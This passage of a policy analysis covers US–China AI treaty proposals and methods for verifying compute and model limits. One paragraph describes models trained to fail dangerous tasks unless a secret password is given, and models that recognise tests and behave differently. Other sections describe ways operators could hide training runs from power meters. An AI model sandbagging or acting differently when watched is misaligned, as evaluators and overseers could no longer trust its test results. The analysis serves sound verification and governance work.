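A simple remedy is to lower the threshold by the same factor of 25. A threshold of 10^26 would then fall to 4 × 10^24, which is about the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek's R1. Anyone has been able to download R1 since January 2025, and those copies could not be recalled by treaty. Only a limit on inference capacity would restrain what people do with models that are already public. However, extra inference is expensive and has diminishing returns, so training thresholds still cover the models that could have the widest effects.

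Drafters also have to decide what counts as training. Ord cites reports that xAI used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. A limit on pre-training alone would have missed about half of that computing. Ord also cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3, work that a developer could describe as ordinary inference.

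### Three proposals and what they count

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the premise that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds such a system with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would limit the number of operations in a training run and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to check. Current, safe uses of AI could continue.

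The MIRI draft limits quality, but it relies on tracking chips and checking how owners use them. The main provision of an earlier draft that Andrea Miotti helped to write, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, was also a ban on building systems above a set amount of computing. The MIRI draft's ban on research would keep better training methods from producing stronger systems within the computing limit. A research ban is harder to define, though, and Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is difficult.

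Critics object that countries outside the agreement would overtake those inside it. MIRI replies that the agreement could work even if some countries stayed out, as long as its members controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is plausible for most countries, since few could build a frontier model without American or Chinese help. But these controls wouldn't be enough to stop China, which makes some of its own chips. Without China, the agreement would be a stricter version of present export controls.

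Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow AI development without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He thought even one or two extra years before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety work.

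Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for American legislation. It calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower frontier development overall. He still rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he would keep export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's main disagreement with MIRI is also over this claim. Slowing down is enough if careful companies can make powerful AI safe, but it only delays the danger if nobody knows how to.

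The speed limit is measured in days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

If a company produced two such models a year and made no progress during the waits, it would lose four to six months a year. By the earlier calculation, a leading American laboratory gains about 5.7 months a year on its Chinese counterpart, so the waits could cancel most or all of that gain. The real loss should be much smaller, because researchers can keep working with the older model. The loss would grow as AI does more of the research.

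Parrack's proposal follows the line between quality and capacity more closely. He would cap the computing that laboratories spend on research and let them use the rest to deploy models. Suppose an American laboratory has 1,050,000 chips and a Chinese one 300,000, and each uses two thirds of them for research, or 700,000 and 200,000. Parrack suggests that the American side could set its research computing at, say, twice the Chinese level, or 400,000 chips, freeing 300,000 for safety, security and customers. By the formula used earlier, the American laboratory's research would still be about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese laboratory's.

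Parrack also argues that a slower pace might not delay progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and steadier work might have avoided some of them. He adds that a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security against theft.

Parrack considers three ways his argument could fail, one of which is that China might pool its computing while American companies stayed separate. By Pilz and Khan's projections, five average Chinese laboratories would together have 650,000 B300-equivalents, and an average top-five American company would have 1.37 million. If each side used two thirds of its chips for research, a cap on research computing at twice the Chinese level would be only about 5 per cent below what the American company already used for research, so it would free almost no computing for safety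 or customers.

The most serious objection to the plan is that export controls might fail while the United States was slowing down, because the plan depends on the American lead in chips. Suppose China used half its chips for research and the United States capped its own research at twice that number of chips. With a lead of 12 to one, the cap would equal about 8 per cent of American chips. A year of unlimited H200 sales could cut the lead to 1.8 to one. The cap would then equal more than half of American chips, and little of the advantage in deployment would remain.

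The third worry is that the United States might slow down too much and let China pull ahead. Parrack's answer is that more computing power speeds up research, so the United States could give up some of its lead for safety. If research returned to full speed and gained 5.7 months a year, closing a three-month gap would take about six months. But that estimate depends on moving the chips back to research immediately. Customers might have long contracts for them by then, and a country with better AI researchers could widen its lead in the meantime.

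Parrack's cap also needs a definition of research. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to fix a training program, the instance is doing research, but the request looks like one from any customer. A cap on experiments and training runs would be easier to apply, but it would let companies run as many AI researchers as they liked.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments are not discussing any of these limits. Their talks in late 2026 cover warnings, testing and human control of weapons, while Washington decides separately on China's access to chips.

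Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the existing trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

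Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the dialogue as covering AI risks and benefits. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

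Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common tests would be a first step towards a limit on quality, since the two countries could not cap ability without agreeing on how to measure it. The incident channel is less developed. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

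Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The disputes over chips and export controls remained open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

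Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". The agreement restricts how armed forces use AI, so it would apply equally to a country with one excellent model and a country running a million copies of a mediocre one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

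## How could model quality and capacity be monitored?

We can already use public evidence to estimate a country's AI computing capacity to within a factor of about two, and inspectors in data centres could count chips far more precisely. Model quality is harder to monitor, because a developer can keep its best model private and a thief can copy one without anyone noticing.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten ways of detecting violations by how much cooperation they need. A government can use satellites without the other side's permission, but inspections require consent. Methods that rely on special chip features also require agreed rules about the hardware.

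### Following the chips

Company accounts and customs records show how many chips a manufacturer sold and where they went first, but not where they are now. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes the other 50,000 among chips that smugglers may have taken to China, though the allegation is unproven.

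The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If investigators found 80 per cent of smuggled chips, the total would be about 350,000, and if they found 10 per cent, it would be 2.8 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so Epoch AI based its middle guess of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It reached the narrower range given earlier by combining this with a second estimate, based on the number of dealers selling banned chips in China and how many each one sells.

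Analysts can also add up the computing that a country's AI services would need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates this at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China, close to the 2.7 million estimated from supply. The weakest part is a guess of 45,000 for surveillance, military and industrial uses, because military AI leaves almost no public trace. A secret project would not show up in this kind of count.

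Manufacturers could build location checks into chips. A trusted server would send the chip a random number, the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back, and the server would time the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

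A slow reply proves much less, since either distance or a poor connection could cause it. A disconnected chip doesn't reply at all, and a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could send its replies from somewhere else. A treaty could rely on this feature only if Huawei's chips had it too. Even a perfect location check would locate only the chip, and its user could be anywhere.

Rented chips therefore need a different kind of record. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 B200 chips (equivalent to about 37,500 H100s) at a Japanese cloud provider. None of those chips had to enter China. Cloud companies know who pays for their machines, so their records could narrow the very wide range of estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent.

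ChinaTalk recommends a know-your-customer rule, like the one that makes banks check who their clients are. Records kept under the rule would show the customer, the type of chip and the hours used. They wouldn't show who was behind a shell company or what the customer ran.

### From cooling towers to a chip count

A data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing it can hold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts use this to estimate a site's size. They look for large buildings with rows of fans, backup generators and an electrical substation, then count the cooling units in satellite images.

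One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model, which it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, puts their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site allows an independent check. It lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, and the industry's standard conversion is 3 gallons a minute for each cooling ton of 4,396 watts:

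144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1 per cent. The computers use somewhat less power than this, because the cooling also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI assumes that a Google site uses at most 1.2 times as much power as its computers do, so the computers in this building use between 175 and 210 megawatts.

The last step divides that power by the power each chip needs:

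chips = computer power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers the other parts of the servers and the network. An Nvidia GB200 chip uses about 1,200 watts, or 2.1 kilowatts with these included. If the building held GB200s and its computers used 200 megawatts, it would have about 96,000 of them, equivalent to 240,000 H100s.

But Google mostly uses its own chips, so Epoch AI infers the likely mix from the chips Google owned when the site opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, or 840 per megawatt. At that rate, the 200-megawatt building would hold 168,000 H100-equivalents instead of 240,000.

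Epoch AI expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by late 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. An analyst who knew the site's exact power but not the age of its chips could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

The power estimate has errors too. Epoch AI believes that 80 per cent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooling for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

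Estimates improve when several sources agree. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Analysts usually have fewer documents for Chinese sites. Epoch AI relied on satellite images for its estimate of Huawei's Horinger campus, and the top of the 90 per cent interval is four times the bottom.

### How much capacity could stay hidden?

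On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with an interval from 30 to 79 per cent. If about 42 million H100-equivalents are running, roughly 23 million of them are at sites the database doesn't list. Most aren't secret, and many are probably in data centres under 100 megawatts, which attract less attention. But a government looking for one hidden site would have to rule out all the ordinary unlisted sites first.

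Monitoring electricity use is one way to find hidden data centers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a utility would normally notice. But the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government could probably power such a site without using the grid. The same computing capacity would also need less power every year, falling to 44 megawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI expects in Omaha in 2028.

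A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month, according to the break-out formula in the previous section. A hidden site of that size would therefore matter to a treaty that capped training runs, but it would add little to the number of instances a large country could run.

The smuggling figures suggest how much a country might conceal in total. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which could do a run of 10^27 operations in about six weeks if they were in one place. At the H100's power draw, that site would need about 860 megawatts, nearly as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Spreading the chips over many buildings would make them easier to hide but harder to use for one large run.

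In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend combining satellite images with suppliers' records, public reports and inspections of suspicious buildings. Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so records from several kinds of supplier could reveal a hidden one. They warn that inspectors would still struggle to find underwater or very well-guarded sites, and that developers are getting better at spreading training over many small clusters. Whistleblowers may be the best way to detect such cases, because building and running a large site takes many people.

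### Why model quality is harder to see

Outside testing works well for models that anyone can download. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the American and British governments could test Kimi K3 soon after Moonshot published its weights. A treaty would also have to cover models that nobody outside the company has seen. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 100 verification researchers, starts from a similar case, Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos.

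Copying model weights is also much easier to hide than moving hardware. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in under seven minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inspector can't rule out other copies by checking that the original is still there.

Tests of a model can also give the wrong answer. A developer can train a model to fail dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password, and testers who don't know the password would judge the model harmless. Even without such training, some models recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Testers can try to bring out hidden abilities by briefly training the model on similar tasks, but they need access to its weights. They also need a large token budget, as AISI's simulated 32-step attack showed.

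Evaluators who work inside a company can see models before release and ask staff what they use. Amodei wants American law to require this. But most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of Anthropic stayed private, so readers have to take METR's word for what it saw. American readers may accept that, but the Chinese government probably wouldn't.

Records of training runs would give inspectors something firmer to check. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit for "training transcripts", in which the developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular points during training. If a run had 1,000 saved copies, an inspector could choose ten of the intervals between them at random, repeat the training for each and check that it produces the next copy. This would take 1 per cent of the original computing. If the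 developer had falsified a fifth of the record, the inspector would have an 89 per cent chance of noticing.

A training transcript shows how much computing and what data went into a model, which roughly limits how good the model can be. It doesn't cover training runs that the developer never declared.

### Telling training from inference

If a treaty limits training or research but lets companies serve customers, inspectors have to tell these activities apart inside the same building. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two approaches. Inspectors can check that the chips run only approved models and do no training, or they can allow some training and check that it stays within the rules. Lui considers the second approach harder but warns against putting all the effort into the first, because a treaty that allows some training needs the second.

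The simplest signal to monitor is electricity use. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and exchange results about once a second, and their power use drops by around 30 per cent during each exchange. Inference has no such regular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. In their simulations, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only two readings a second, so inspectors could fit one to an existing building.

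They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. The only one that often worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle by a large, random amount. The best version hid training in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the meter still detected 87 per cent of the runs. Longer monitoring would have caught almost none of the rest. With this method, the operator needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

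The evidence has important gaps, because Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data centres and measured the overhead of hiding on a very small model. An operator could also smooth out the rhythm by putting batteries between the chips and the meter, although inspectors could then meter the batteries too. Honest operators might set off false alarms, because a large batch of test questions can make chips work in a similar rhythm.

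Tests on real chips have used closer measurements. Kimpson and colleagues cite an experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a probe around a chip's power cables and distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Their four ways of hiding training reduced the chip's output by 28 to 69 per cent. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2 per cent accuracy using the chip's own readings, but accuracy fell to 43–87 per cent on the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work.

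Inspectors could learn more from the data moving through the network, but companies don't want to show them customers' messages or model weights. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, nacicankaya proposes a device on the data centre's cables that computes hashes of all traffic, short fingerprints that nobody can convert back into the original data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose a few at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed computer, which checks the data against the hashes, reruns the approved model and reports only whether the answers match.

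The operator can't change the data afterwards without changing the hash, and doesn't know in advance which answers the inspectors will choose. If 1 per cent of the answers didn't come from the approved model, checking 500 of them would catch at least one false answer 99 per cent of the time. Inspectors can therefore rerun only a small share of the data centre's output.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to rerun a computation to check it. The operator would send a short mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that cuts the time needed to produce such a proof from minutes to milliseconds, but it covers only inference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a processor to each AI chip that issues a receipt for the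 chip's work. One unsolved problem is that a developer could hide the results of undeclared computing in what looks like ordinary training data.

Companies could also keep the records themselves. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job with its chip-hours, model and purpose, then publish the totals. In their example, research on making models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's computing without pacing and 20 per cent with it. They say the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but estimate that stronger audits could cut the error to about 6 per cent. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored computing.

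These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and permits | Power and rough chip count of large sites | In regular use |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | Training or inference | Tests on real chips |
| Meter on a building's power supply | Training or inference | Simulations |
| Network hashes and reruns | Whether answers came from an approved model | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of H200s |
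| Cryptographic proofs | Whether answers came from an approved model | Research methods, for inference only |
| Extra processor in each chip | What each chip has run | Design |
| Audited computing logs | How a company divides its computing | Proposal |

The pilot in the table comes from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford and many other institutions, judged that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Until then, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, according to David (in Somerville) in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026). The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China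 to prepare verification measures now.

Better tools for checking workloads wouldn't solve the problem of hidden sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a proposal to record all the traffic in a cluster, excludes undeclared computing. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* also excludes it, describing unknown data centres as a very important problem that needs political solutions more than technical ones.

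### How large a breach could a monitor detect?

Pilz and Khan estimate that the top American developers have a 10 to 1 lead, with an 80 per cent interval from 6 to 18. If a treaty fixed the ratio at 10 to 1 and China secretly exceeded its limit by 10 per cent, the true ratio would become 9.1 to 1, well inside that interval.

The table shows the chance of detecting breaches of different sizes. It assumes that errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, and that monitors set the threshold for an accusation so that an honest country has a 5 per cent chance of being accused.

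| Actual amount of computing | Public national estimate (80% interval of 6 to 18) | Satellite estimate of one site's power (80% within 1.4 times) | Inspectors' count (80% within 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over the limit | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| 50% over | 24% | 46% | Almost 100% |
| Twice the limit | 49% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Three times the limit | 82% | 99% | Almost 100% |

With public estimates, monitors would catch a 10 per cent breach 8 per cent of the time, barely more often than they would wrongly accuse a country that was complying. China would have to triple its computing before they had a good chance of noticing. The inspectors' 5 per cent error is an assumption, but counting chips in a building they can enter should be at least that accurate. Their count would still miss any building they didn't know about.

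Monitors can detect changes somewhat better than totals. If analysts miss the same 500,000 chips every year, their estimate of growth will still be right. But a cheating country would hide its new chips, so the number analysts missed would grow.

A 10 per cent breach could matter a great deal. For the United States it would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, or 70 per cent of China's stock. For China it would be about 420,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in a week. The 6 per cent error that Dean and Larsen hope for could also be significant. If it means 6 per cent of a company's computing, an average leading American developer could hide about 82,000 B300-equivalents, nearly two thirds of what its average Chinese counterpart has.

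A limit on model quality would be no easier to enforce, because quality is hard to measure precisely. Anyone can download Kimi K2.6, but the uncertainty interval around its score on Epoch AI's index is still as wide as nine months of progress.

Nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty. According to Daley (2026) in *Proving the Negative*, the disagreement between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests came down, in early 1963, to how many on-site inspections each country would accept per year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. Inspections mattered because distant instruments could confuse small underground explosions with earthquakes.

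The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where the United States and the Soviet Union could detect them, but did not ban underground tests. An AI treaty without inspections could similarly limit only chip factories and the largest data centres, but countries could then build as many smaller sites as they liked.
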